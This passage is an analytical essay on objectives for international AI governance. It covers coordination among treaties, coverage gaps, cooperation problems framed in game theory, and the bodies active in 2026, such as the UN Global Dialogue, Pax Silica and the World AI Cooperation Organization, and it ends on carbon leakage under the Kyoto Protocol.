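# Coordination, comprehensive coverage, cooperation over competition and collective benefit as objectives for international AI governance

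## The four objectives and what each one asks for

International AI governance is the body of rules, institutions and shared expectations through which governments manage the effects of artificial intelligence across borders. A company can train an AI system in one country and sell it in fifty others, so national law can address only part of the problem. Scholars of international relations call a settled arrangement for one area of policy a regime. *Structural causes and regime consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gave the usual definition, which is the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge. A regime is broader than an organisation. The trade regime, for example, includes the World Trade Organization and the promises and habits that let governments predict one another's tariffs.

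In February 2019, *A Proposal for International AI Governance* (Kemp, Cihon and colleagues, 2019) set out what a regime for AI should achieve. Luke Kemp, Haydn Belfield, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Zoe Cremer of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote it with Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Jade Leung of Oxford University's Center for the Governance of AI. They addressed it to the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which António Guterres had created on 12 July 2018 with the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma of Alibaba as chairs (IISD, 2019). The panel invited outside contributions in October 2018 and received more than a hundred (Digital Watch, *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*).

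The panel covered digital technology in general, but Kemp and colleagues argued that AI would determine whether digital cooperation succeeded. They listed problems that were already present or close, such as algorithmic bias, AI-aided cybercrime and surveillance. They also listed more distant ones, such as mass labour displacement, disrupted military balances and machines as capable as an average person at most tasks. They wanted governments to address both together, because early choices would shape later ones.

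### How the text words them

The first objective is coordinating and "catalysing" work on AI under existing treaties and organisations. Kemp and colleagues had in mind the International Maritime Organisation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and the Council of Europe's conventions on cybercrime and on the automatic processing of data. They found many of these efforts fragmented in membership and function, and wanted separate standards to reinforce one another rather than clash. They left open whether a coordinator should only pass information between these bodies or have authority to settle their disagreements.

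Comprehensive coverage means filling gaps in international governance. Kemp and colleagues give three examples of issues it doesn't cover: AI-enabled surveillance, cyberwarfare and the use of AI in decision-making. A regime can also have gaps in its membership. If a rule on surveillance technology binds only thirty states, everyone else remains free to sell it. Kemp and colleagues discuss participation under institutional design rather than coverage, and propose voting rights for non-state groups as well as governments, on the model of the International Labour Organization.

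The third objective, cooperation over competition, is narrower than its title suggests. It covers collaboration "between AI groups on projects for the public good". Readers often take the title to mean curbing a race in which each side cuts back on safety or restraint because it fears the other will get ahead, but the definition would not oblige anyone to slow down. Two laboratories could run a joint project on crop disease and compete as hard as before on everything else.

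Collective benefit combines two aims, "benevolent, responsible development" and the equitable distribution of benefits. A developer might pursue one without the other, for example by working very carefully but sharing nothing, or by giving away models it built carelessly.

Kemp and colleagues neither ranked the four objectives nor argued for each one separately. They asked the UN panel to study trade-offs among the many published sets of AI ethics principles, but did not discuss trade-offs among their own objectives. The omission is probably due to the submission being only a few pages long, but a negotiator would find no guidance in it if, say, attracting wide membership required weakening the rules.

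### The proposed bodies and the UN panel's own options

Kemp and colleagues suggested three bodies that could form part of the regime. One was a coordinator and catalyser of international AI law, modelled on the UN Environment Programme, which aligned existing environmental agreements and helped bring about new ones, including the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Such a body would serve coordination, and it would also serve coverage by prompting treaties on neglected issues.

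Another was an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, which would measure and forecast the progress and effects of AI systems, with a full assessment every three years and faster reports on special issues. It would supply evidence for all four objectives but would not carry out any of them. The UN has since moved towards a similar body, with Guterres proposing a scientific panel of 40 experts to the General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*.

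The last was a UN AI Research Organisation, or UNAIRO. Governments would fund it jointly, and its staff would build AI for public purposes such as meeting the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. As a secondary task, it could do basic research on AI techniques under the safest conditions possible. UNAIRO most clearly fits the text's definition of cooperation over competition, and its products would count towards collective benefit.

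As Kemp and colleagues describe them, none of these bodies would inspect laboratories, limit what states may build or penalise states that break their commitments. Such bodies suit a programme of joint work, but they would do little about a race to develop AI, except perhaps by drawing some talent away from those competing.

The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation published its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019. It counted more than a thousand mechanisms for digital cooperation and found six gaps in them, two of which relate directly to the Cambridge and Oxford list. The mechanisms overlapped so much that small countries and firms could not find a way to take part, and many technical and standard-setting bodies did not include developing countries enough, or included them without the means to participate. The panel thus treated missing participants as a separate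 gap and linked it to poor coordination, because overlapping forums exclude those who cannot afford to attend them all.

For a remedy the panel offered three architectures:

- Internet Governance Forum Plus would strengthen an existing UN discussion forum in which governments, companies and civil society meet. A new "policy incubator" would look for regulatory gaps and draft proposals, and a help desk would direct governments to advice.
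- The distributed co-governance architecture would copy the self-organising networks that run the internet's technical standards. Networks of interested parties would design voluntary norms, and governments would decide whether to turn them into law.
- The digital commons architecture would borrow from the treatment of the sea and outer space as shared domains. Different organisations would each lead work on one issue and report to an annual meeting, with a small UN secretariat in support.

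All three options cover digital policy as a whole, and none would itself make binding rules. The panel's members did not agree on which they preferred, so they recommended a consultation starting from the three options. Guterres followed with a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in June 2020. The panel's proposals were much looser than the dedicated UN regime that Kemp and colleagues had wanted.

### Public goods, externalities and three kinds of problem

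Judging whether any such body could work requires knowing why states do not do these things on their own. One helpful idea from economics is the public good, which nobody can be excluded from and which one person's use does not diminish. The protection of the ozone layer is an example. Kemp and colleagues use the term more loosely, to mean general welfare, when they write of projects for "the public good". A medical AI system may do great good, but it is not a public good in the economist's sense if its owner charges for access. A published method for preventing accidents comes closer to that sense.

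An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Pollution is the standard example, and Kemp and colleagues suggested applying the "polluter pays" principle from environmental law to AI. AI may produce much larger externalities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models loss of control over a superintelligent system as a cost that would fall on the developer's rivals as well as on the developer. Someone who bears only part of a cost will tend to spend too little on preventing it.

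A government can tax, subsidise or forbid within its own country, but nobody can do so between countries. Barrett pointed out in the *Duke Environmental Law & Policy Forum* that a state need not join a treaty, and that if it joins and then breaks the terms, others may be unable to make it comply. An agreement therefore has to give its members their own reasons to stay. How hard that is depends on how each party ranks the possible outcomes, and game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, classifies situations by these rankings. In the tables below, 4 marks the outcome a person likes best and 1 the outcome they like least, with Anna's number first. The numbers show only the order of preference, not its strength.

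In a coordination problem, each party does best by matching the other. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart.

| | Ben goes to Anna's favourite | Ben goes to his own favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna goes to her own favourite** | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Anna goes to Ben's favourite** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Once the friends have settled on either shop, neither gains by going elsewhere. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, calls such arrangements self-enforcing because anyone who breaks the rule suffers immediately from the breach itself, as with traffic lights, and not from anyone's retaliation. The friends may still quarrel over which shop to choose, as states do over whose technical standard to adopt, but not over cheating afterwards.

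A cooperation problem is harder to solve than a coordination problem. Stein calls it collaboration, and game theorists call it the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two flatmates share a dirty kitchen. Each would most like the other to do all the cleaning and would least like to do it all alone, but both would rather share the work than leave the kitchen dirty.

| | Ben cleans | Ben leaves it |
|---|---|---|
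| **Anna cleans** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anna leaves it** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Anna does better by not cleaning, whether Ben cleans (4 against 3) or doesn't (2 against 1). Ben reasons the same way, so neither cleans and they get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had cleaned. A promise to clean does not change these payoffs, so Stein holds that collaboration needs ways to monitor cheating and secure compliance.

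Repeated dealings can encourage cooperation. Flatmates who expect to share a kitchen for years can respond to someone who neglects the cleaning by neglecting it too. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, counts the prospect of continued dealings among the main conditions for cooperation between states, but adds that cooperation gets harder as the number of players rises. Stein is more doubtful because states can disappear, the stakes are often very high, and a government that fears exploitation will defect unless it has an agreement to rely on.

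The assurance problem lies between these two. Each party prefers to show restraint if it is confident that the other will too. Oye illustrates this with the traditional story of the stag hunt. If the hunters all hold their places, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a passing rabbit, the stag escapes and those who stayed in place go hungry.

| | Ben waits for the stag | Ben chases a rabbit |
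|---|---|---|
| **Anna waits for the stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Anna chases a rabbit** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Anna doesn't want to cheat a partner who holds his place, and she chases rabbits only if she doubts that he will. The pair therefore need credible information about each other. Providing that information is less demanding than punishment, though it may still be hard between hostile states.

In some situations, agreement is unnecessary or impossible. Oye calls a situation harmony when each side would do the right thing whatever the other did, and deadlock when at least one side prefers conflict to a deal. He repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning to check for these simple cases first. If two governments would both rather race than accept limits, better institutions will not help them, because an agreement would bring no shared gain.

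### Which objective meets which problem

The objectives' names can be confusing because coordination is not always a coordination problem in the game-theoretic sense, and cooperation over competition may be a cooperation problem, an assurance problem or a deadlock. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic scenarios about AI risk, treats setting standards as a coordination problem, adopting safe practices as a stag hunt and racing for capability as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

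Aligning standards and definitions across existing treaties is mostly a coordination problem in the strict sense, because all sides gain from compatible rules and have little reason to break them once agreed. The exception is competition between agencies, since an agency may prefer a larger mandate to a more orderly system. The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation described agencies that expanded their mandates to cover digital issues and then came into conflict.

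The problem that comprehensive coverage poses depends on which gap needs closing. Limits on cyberwarfare look like a cooperation problem, since each state gains from keeping its own attack tools whether or not others give theirs up. Rules for how public offices use algorithms can work well in one country even if its neighbours have none. When some countries stay outside an agreement, they can profit by hosting what its members restrict.

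As Kemp and colleagues word it, cooperation over competition is largely a question of who pays. If the results of a joint laboratory are open to all, each government would like the others to fund it. Restraining a race is a different problem, and scholars disagree about its structure. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma, then disputes that racing serves anyone's interest. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the same contest can be harmony, a race or a problem of trust, depending largely on how bad the players think a loss of control would be.

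The distribution part of collective benefit fits none of the three tables. A state that holds a valuable technology may lose by sharing it. It will share out of generosity or in exchange for something, such as access to markets, political support or another state's promise of restraint.

These differences limit what one can infer from the history of other agreements. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticised the habit of treating the Prisoner's Dilemma as the only problem of collective action. Martin, in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, expected broad multilateral institutions to suit coordination problems but fit collaboration problems badly. Barrett (2012), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, likewise finds that treaties are better at guiding states to an outcome they would all then keep to than at enforcing restraint when each state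 gains by defecting. Decades of compatible telephone networks are therefore weak evidence that rivals would honour a limit on training AI models. Likewise, a broken arms treaty is no reason to expect a standards body to fail. Neither case gives much evidence about whether rich states would pay to give poorer ones access.

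## Coordination: making separate treaties and bodies fit together

AI governance involves many poorly connected treaties and bodies, which makes coordination difficult even though it ought to be the easiest of the four objectives. Scholars call this a regime complex, meaning several overlapping regimes on one issue with none in charge of the others. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives climate change as an example. Climate policy involves treaties, a scientific panel, development banks, the World Meteorological Organization, networks of cities and coalitions of private financiers, and nobody directs them all.

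### What poor coordination costs

Governments needed a large staff to follow AI diplomacy in the summer of 2026, and small foreign ministries had to skip most of it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes about six weeks of meetings that began with a G7 summit in France and a US-led summit in Washington. Three UN meetings then overlapped in Geneva between 6 and 10 July, followed by a Chinese conference and a series of Asia-Pacific ministerial meetings. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) notes that although hundreds of guides and frameworks exist, only a few states take part continuously in the most significant efforts.

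Environmental policy has had this problem for longer. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) reports that lawyers speak of "treaty congestion" because hundreds of environmental agreements each have their own meetings, reporting duties and secretariat. This burdens poorer states and civil society groups most. Separate bodies also duplicate work. Each one that takes up AI has to find its own machine learning experts, who are scarce and in high demand elsewhere.

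Separate bodies can also produce rules that contradict each other, as when the ozone treaty encouraged substitute gases that warm the climate. In AI, governments often endorse the same principle but apply it in contradictory ways. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of fairness, which every G20 member supports. Putting fairness into practice has involved bans on facial recognition in the EU, while China, in the name of social stability, permits software that recognises ethnicity. A coordinator could expose that difference but probably not remove it, because the EU and China disagree about what is fair.

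Incident reporting is a better candidate. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 dialogue at which experts warned that if jurisdictions record AI incidents by different methods, the results won't be comparable. New York and California have already worked together on a definition of an AI incident, and neither state gives up anything important by using the other's wording.

Some bodies do not need to coordinate. Roberts and colleagues see little reason for UN negotiators on autonomous weapons to align their work with technical committees that write risk-management standards for businesses. They regard AI as a set of loosely connected problems, so a coordinator would first have to work out which problems affect one another.

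### What a coordinator does

The natural first step is mapping, which means listing which organisation has a mandate for what, then looking for duplication and gaps. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) gives this job to an "analyser" and cites the European Commission's 2021 review of where EU countries had yet to put agreed AI measures in place. Mapping requires access to information but no authority over anyone.

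A coordinator can then help organisations exchange information and agree on common terms. Stix suggests starting points such as certification schemes, testing procedures and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Part of the coordinator's role is to organise work that its members would otherwise each do alone.

Settling overlaps is harder because if two agencies both write rules on medical AI, one may have to give up part of its mandate, along with some budget and influence. Roberts and colleagues recommend that organisations negotiate their mandates and set up procedures for resolving conflicts. Where the map shows a gap, a coordinator can also bring governments together to negotiate a new treaty.

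A coordinator with no authority over the bodies it coordinates tends to fail when their interests diverge. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which Kemp and colleagues took as their model in 2019, is an example. Cihon and colleagues point out that environmental agreements do not have to defer to UNEP when they overlap or compete, and say this has led to turf wars, inefficiency and sometimes contradictory policies. The UN's Internet Governance Forum is similarly weak because it has no mandate to consolidate even the principles, let alone negotiate an agreement.

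UNEP's record is better where treaty members wanted coordination. The Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions on hazardous chemicals and waste used to run largely separately. Their member governments decided in 2008 and 2009 to bring the work together, and the conventions now share services and hold their main conferences back to back. UNEP supported the change but could not have imposed it. Coordinating three closely related treaties is also a much smaller task than coordinating everything that touches AI.

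Even a coordinator without formal powers affects who gets heard. Stix argues that it will amplify the interests its members share, and that its founders will set its early direction. Efforts that start with more resources are likely to dominate the common position, and can also hedge by joining several coordinating bodies. Admitting more members makes the coordinator more representative, but members then need more time to reach an understanding before work begins.

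### Agreeing on a standard and fighting over whose it is

States that all want a common standard may still disagree about whose to adopt. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Stephen Krasner argued that, on matters such as dividing the radio spectrum, governments disagreed less about whether to coordinate than about which of several workable arrangements to choose.

Power then decided the outcome. A strong state could keep others out of the negotiation, move first so that the rest had to follow, or change what others stood to gain by tying the standard to something else they wanted. Anna, for example, moves first if she sits down in her favourite shop and texts Ben that she has already ordered. Ben will join her, and neither will want to leave, but the arrangement favours Anna. A country that has grown stronger since the original bargain has reason to reopen it.

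A technical body can do much to align national rules when mismatches are dangerous, as they are in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency created by the 1944 Chicago Convention, adopts standards on subjects such as air traffic control, pilot licensing and passports. A state that cannot meet a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. Airlines that fly abroad must land under other countries' rules, so nearly every government has a reason to conform.

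Countries' compliance still varies with their money and skill, and ICAO has little power to punish them. Some of the pressure to comply comes from the United States, which controls access to a large market. Since 1992, its Federal Aviation Administration has checked whether foreign regulators meet ICAO standards. If a country's regulator fails, its airlines cannot start new services to the US.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has a mixed record on coordination. Twenty European states founded it in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks, and it now oversees telephone country codes and the international division of radio frequencies. These arrangements have lasted because two strong transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other. In 1965 and 1966, however, ITU members failed to agree on a single system for colour television. France and the Soviet Union backed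 one, West Germany backed another, and the United States already used a third. A French set that could not show German broadcasts was only a nuisance, and each side wanted to protect its manufacturers. The ITU later approved five radio technologies for third-generation mobile phones instead of one.

AI standards look more like television standards than radio frequencies. If two countries test chatbots differently, a company can usually sell in both by paying for a second set of tests. This duplication is wasteful, but it may not be enough to make a government abandon rules that suit its own firms. Roberts and colleagues note that four bodies, including the ITU and the International Organization for Standardization, have worked on AI standards, so companies can choose the one they prefer. They also doubt that firms will voluntarily write strict protections into standards, since firms have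 the least to gain from such protections.

Competition over whose rules prevail is already visible. Roberts and colleagues describe China exporting technology standards through its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, while companies outside Europe often adjust to EU rules so they can sell there. The Carnegie Endowment points to increasingly contentious elections for the ITU's leadership. Some participants in the July 2026 dialogue thought the US and China might split over standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

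### One central body or many

If a coordinator without authority is weak, governments could instead put AI under one body with real powers. Cihon, Maas and Kemp all signed the 2019 submission asking for new UN bodies, but they were more hesitant a year later. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree, with trade highly centralised because the World Trade Organization (WTO) covers most of it, and environmental policy much less so.

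The clearest argument for a central body is the power it could have. The WTO made equal treatment of its members a basic rule of world trade, and its influence extends well beyond trade. Cihon and colleagues describe a "chilling" effect on environmental treaties, whose negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules. They present this as evidence of the WTO's strength, but it also shows the harm a powerful central body can do, because trade measures are among the few penalties an environmental treaty can use. A central AI body with a mainly commercial purpose might likewise discourage other organisations from writing safety rules.

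Efficiency also favours centralisation. One secretariat can serve all members, who then have fewer meetings to attend and fewer reports to write.

On the other hand, agreements among many countries can take a long time to negotiate and bring into force. In 1947, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), 19 countries took 8 months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and involved 125 parties, took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of having more parties, because the Uruguay Round also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. Still, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues expect AI to be especially difficult, because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and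 companies know more about the technology than governments do.

A central body may also be brittle. The features that make it stable can prevent it from adapting. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. A central body gives lobbyists a single target, and its public failure could discredit later and better proposals, whereas a system of separate bodies collapses only if they all fail together. But spreading authority across several bodies does not reliably protect against capture, because powerful governments and companies can afford to send people to every forum, unlike their smaller rivals.

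Forum shopping, in which a government or company picks the venue most likely to give it what it wants, has both helped and hurt. When developing countries tried to address intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference, richer states tried to move the issue to the World Intellectual Property Organization and later to the WTO, over the developing countries' protests. Campaigners against landmines left a slow-moving UN process and obtained a ban, the Ottawa Treaty, outside it. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most of the successful moves, which suggests that an open choice of forums mainly benefits the powerful.

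They conclude that design details matter more than the degree of centralisation, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation. They also acknowledge that institutional structure may not be the main problem. The WTO and the International Monetary Fund had American support, and may simply have formalised American power. States that lead in autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare have broadly opposed treaties on both, and a new organisation would not change their interests.

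Roberts and colleagues more firmly oppose a central regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees civilian nuclear material. AI affects far more activities than nuclear power does, so a regulator would need unprecedented powers. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but gained substantive powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Roberts and colleagues also argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear materials, but this argument is weaker. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in 2026 that the United States held about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent, so a body concerned only with the largest AI systems would have few places to monitor.

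### Who does what at the end of 2026

Governments have not built a central body. They have added several new ones, which differ in membership and in what they are for.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | Form | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members may attend | Discussion forum | Comparing approaches and priorities |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts | Advisory panel | Annual reports on the evidence |
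| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Seven advanced economies and the EU | Voluntary code and reporting framework | Conduct of companies developing advanced AI |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the US | Non-binding declaration | Supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories, led by China | Intergovernmental organisation | Cooperation and wider access to AI |

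The UN Global Dialogue has the widest reach. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than a thousand organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Scientific Panel presented its first report there. The panel's chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The attendance shows interest more than agreement. The United States sent a White House adviser rather than a senior figure, and some participants in the dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarise found the Geneva discussion abstract.

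The G7 began its Hiroshima process in 2023. Officials updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders' texts from the June summit did not mention it. The leaders focused on child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure, and met the heads of several AI companies over lunch. France also brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions.

Pax Silica has a narrower purpose. The US State Department launched it in December 2025, and ten new partners, including the EU, Germany and Kazakhstan, joined at its June 2026 summit. The department has offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects, starting with a trial of faster customs handling in Panama. Several experts in the July dialogue asked what the initiative had to offer without a public plan. Many of its signatories appeared to want assurance that they would keep their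 access to the United States' most capable models.

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Under the agreement, the organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai and will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, had signed by 31 July, bringing the total to 36 (Fudan University, 2026).

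Some participants in the July dialogue dismissed the organisation as largely for show, with no Western members and few African ones. The point about Africa is doubtful, since AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African countries among the 29 founders. It is fairer to question whether the organisation will do much, since signing takes little effort and the participants saw no clear commitments. They thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing models openly than through diplomacy.

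The American and Chinese groupings compete for influence, but they do not exclude each other's members. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement in July. Brazil took part in the G7's discussions and also helped found the Chinese grouping in Shanghai. Such countries can carry information between the two sides, but also use each side's interest in them to win concessions from the other.

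*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that the UN's Scientific Panel take on a guiding and coordinating role. It also presents the Chinese-style objection to exclusive groupings, which it calls "small cliques".

Chinese officials likewise contrasted their own organisation with an exclusive club. Giving the panel that role would be risky, because its chairs have tried to keep it out of policy and governments that dislike its guidance on who should do what might begin to distrust its science.

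### Two attempts to measure the field

Two studies have tried to describe this landscape systematically. *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg, 2025) codes more than a hundred institutions. A related paper, Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, explains the general approach of describing a regime complex by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, using data on AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. According to the summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 study found a field without a hierarchy, concentrated in Europe and only weakly divided by function. Weak division by function would be expected if many organisations were doing similar work, though it doesn't prove that the work is redundant. The 2025 study maps how institutions relate rather than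 what they value, and it ends before the newest ones appeared.

Guey and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a smaller sample of 15 instruments and asked what each one stands for. They scored the emphasis each founding text places on a set of principles as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

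They also rated breadth of membership from 0 (a club) to 1 (a universal body) and formalisation from 0 to 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Seven of the 15 show the pattern.

| Instrument | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
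| UNESCO Recommendation on AI Ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| OECD AI Principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Western-led bodies tend to select members by shared values or region and to emphasise rights and safety. Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combines membership open to every state, regardless of its values, with a focus on development. They think the Chinese-led body will most likely serve as a place where developing countries form a common position to take elsewhere.

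The gap Guey and colleagues identify is narrower than it sounds, because UNESCO's recommendation is also universal and scores +1.0. That is half a point below China's 2023 initiative, the smallest step in the scoring. The formula also treats safety and development as opposites, so a body that emphasises everything can score the same as one that emphasises very little. Guey and colleagues did not test whether independent coders would give the same scores, and they acknowledge comparing China's early declarations with negotiated legal texts.

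Their draft dates from June 2026, a month before the signing, so it describes a proposal. They expected members to be mainly developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, which fits the list of signatories. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 mostly advanced economies founded in 2020, but at least two of the Shanghai signatories (Brazil and Serbia) had already joined it. The founding agreement and its list of signatories would probably raise the organisation's formalisation score.

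### Whether rival forums help by experimenting

Some scholars welcome having many separate bodies because they can try different policies at once, and governments can copy whatever works. They call this polycentric governance. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that only networked and distributed cooperation can respond to the pace of AI. Separate efforts have helped in other fields. Some analysts credit the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on climate with obtaining voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind, while the main UN talks were stuck.

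Bodies can learn from each other's experiments only if they attempt the same task and someone compares the results. Pax Silica tries to secure supply chains, while the World AI Cooperation Organization tries to widen access to AI, so comparing them would reveal little about which method is better. Comparison is more promising in the testing of AI models, where the ITU has been working on benchmarks and a Chinese government academy invited organisations worldwide in July 2026 to pool their evaluation methods. The UN Scientific Panel also plans a brief on how effective different governance instruments are, which could provide some of the missing comparison.

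Separate efforts can also merge over time, as GATT and many regional and sectoral trade agreements eventually did in the WTO. Cihon and colleagues stress that this took decades, with long periods of forum shopping and inaction. They propose monitoring whether AI bodies contradict one another, take steps to work together or fill gaps unprompted. Surveys of officials and computer analysis of the bodies' documents could help a government judge whether the system was organising itself or needed a stronger centre.

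A more basic objection is that rivals in a security contest are not experimenting. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) accepts that a regime complex describes reasonably well how commercial AI is governed, through technical standards and overlapping regulations. But where states pursue advanced AI for strategic advantage, it describes "opposed security architectures pursuing mutually exclusive objectives". Better liaison between secretariats would do little to reconcile those objectives. The distinction seems right for military AI and export controls, but many subjects fall between commercial governance and strategic rivalry, including incident reporting and the security of openly released models.

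Participants in the July 2026 dialogue expected little from the UN General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue, such as how to respond to incidents involving open models. One speaker thought the UN could most plausibly act like an orchestra's conductor, working through existing institutions rather than creating new frameworks. The UN holds that role only temporarily for now, because the General Assembly has authorised just one more session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

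## Comprehensive coverage: gaps in issues and gaps in membership

Existing AI treaties and forums could leave out whole subjects and countries even if they fitted together perfectly. An issue gap is an activity that no international rule addresses, such as an army's use of AI to break into another country's computer networks. A membership gap is a country that a rule does not bind. Governments close an issue gap by negotiating a new rule, which may need only a few signatures, and a membership gap by persuading more countries to accept an existing one.

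One reason to close issue gaps is that harm in a neglected field can cross borders. An exemption can also weaken related rules. If a law restricts facial recognition by the police but not by the intelligence service, a government can have the intelligence service buy the system and pass the results to the police.

Wider membership can be defended on grounds of effectiveness and fairness. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert advisory body, holds that AI regimes "must also span the globe to be effective". The advisory body argued that gaps in the rules would let countries compete to offer the weakest protections and would make incidents involving several jurisdictions harder to handle. It also thought that people affected by AI deserve a say in how governments control it. The fairness argument applies to every country, but the effectiveness argument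 applies only to those whose conduct could undo the rules. The more easily the regulated activity can move between countries, the more countries that includes.

### How leakage works

Economists use the term "leakage" for the movement of a restricted activity to places the rules don't reach, and have studied it most closely in climate policy. If one country charges cement makers for their carbon emissions and its neighbour doesn't, cement from the first country becomes more expensive. Builders there import more from the neighbour, and a company planning a new kiln has a reason to build it across the border. Emissions fall in the first country and rise in the second. Leakage can also work through fuel prices. If the first country burns less coal, coal gets cheaper on the world market and factories elsewhere can afford to burn more of it.

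The leakage rate shows how much of the reduction disappears in this way:

leakage rate = rise in the activity outside the rules ÷ fall in the activity inside the rules

Economists first estimated the leakage rate with computer models of the world economy. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) cites estimates from 5 to 130 per cent. In one simulation that Aichele and Felbermayr describe elsewhere, the mostly rich countries of the OECD cut their emissions by 2,197 million tonnes and emissions in other countries rise by 142 million tonnes, a rate of about 6.5 per cent. A rate of 100 per cent means that the rules have only moved the activity, and the rate can be even higher if production moves to places with dirtier factories.

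### What happened under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for 37 industrialised countries and the EU, but none for developing countries such as China and India. The United States refused to ratify it, partly because of that omission.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, asked whether countries with Kyoto limits had reduced the emissions they caused or only the emissions within their borders. They calculated each country's carbon footprint, which is its domestic emissions plus those from making its imports, minus those from making its exports. Their data ran from 1995 to 2007 and covered 40 countries, which produced more than 80 per cent of the world's emissions. They used records of what each industry buys from the others, so a steelworks' emissions from supplying a foreign car factory counted towards the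 footprint of the country where the car was finally bought.

They then compared the average for 1997–2000 with the average for 2004–2007, since most members ratified in between. Countries that expected their emissions to fall anyway had the least to lose by accepting a limit, so a simple comparison could credit the treaty with reductions that would have happened without it (a selection effect). Aichele and Felbermayr therefore looked for factors that made a country more likely to accept a limit but did not directly affect its emissions. They chose membership of the International Criminal Court, both the country's own and that of nearby countries, and earlier population growth.

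By this method, Kyoto lowered members' domestic emissions by about 7 per cent compared with what they would otherwise have been, but had no measurable effect on their carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything they consume, including imports. Net carbon imports rose by about 14 percentage points as a share of domestic emissions.

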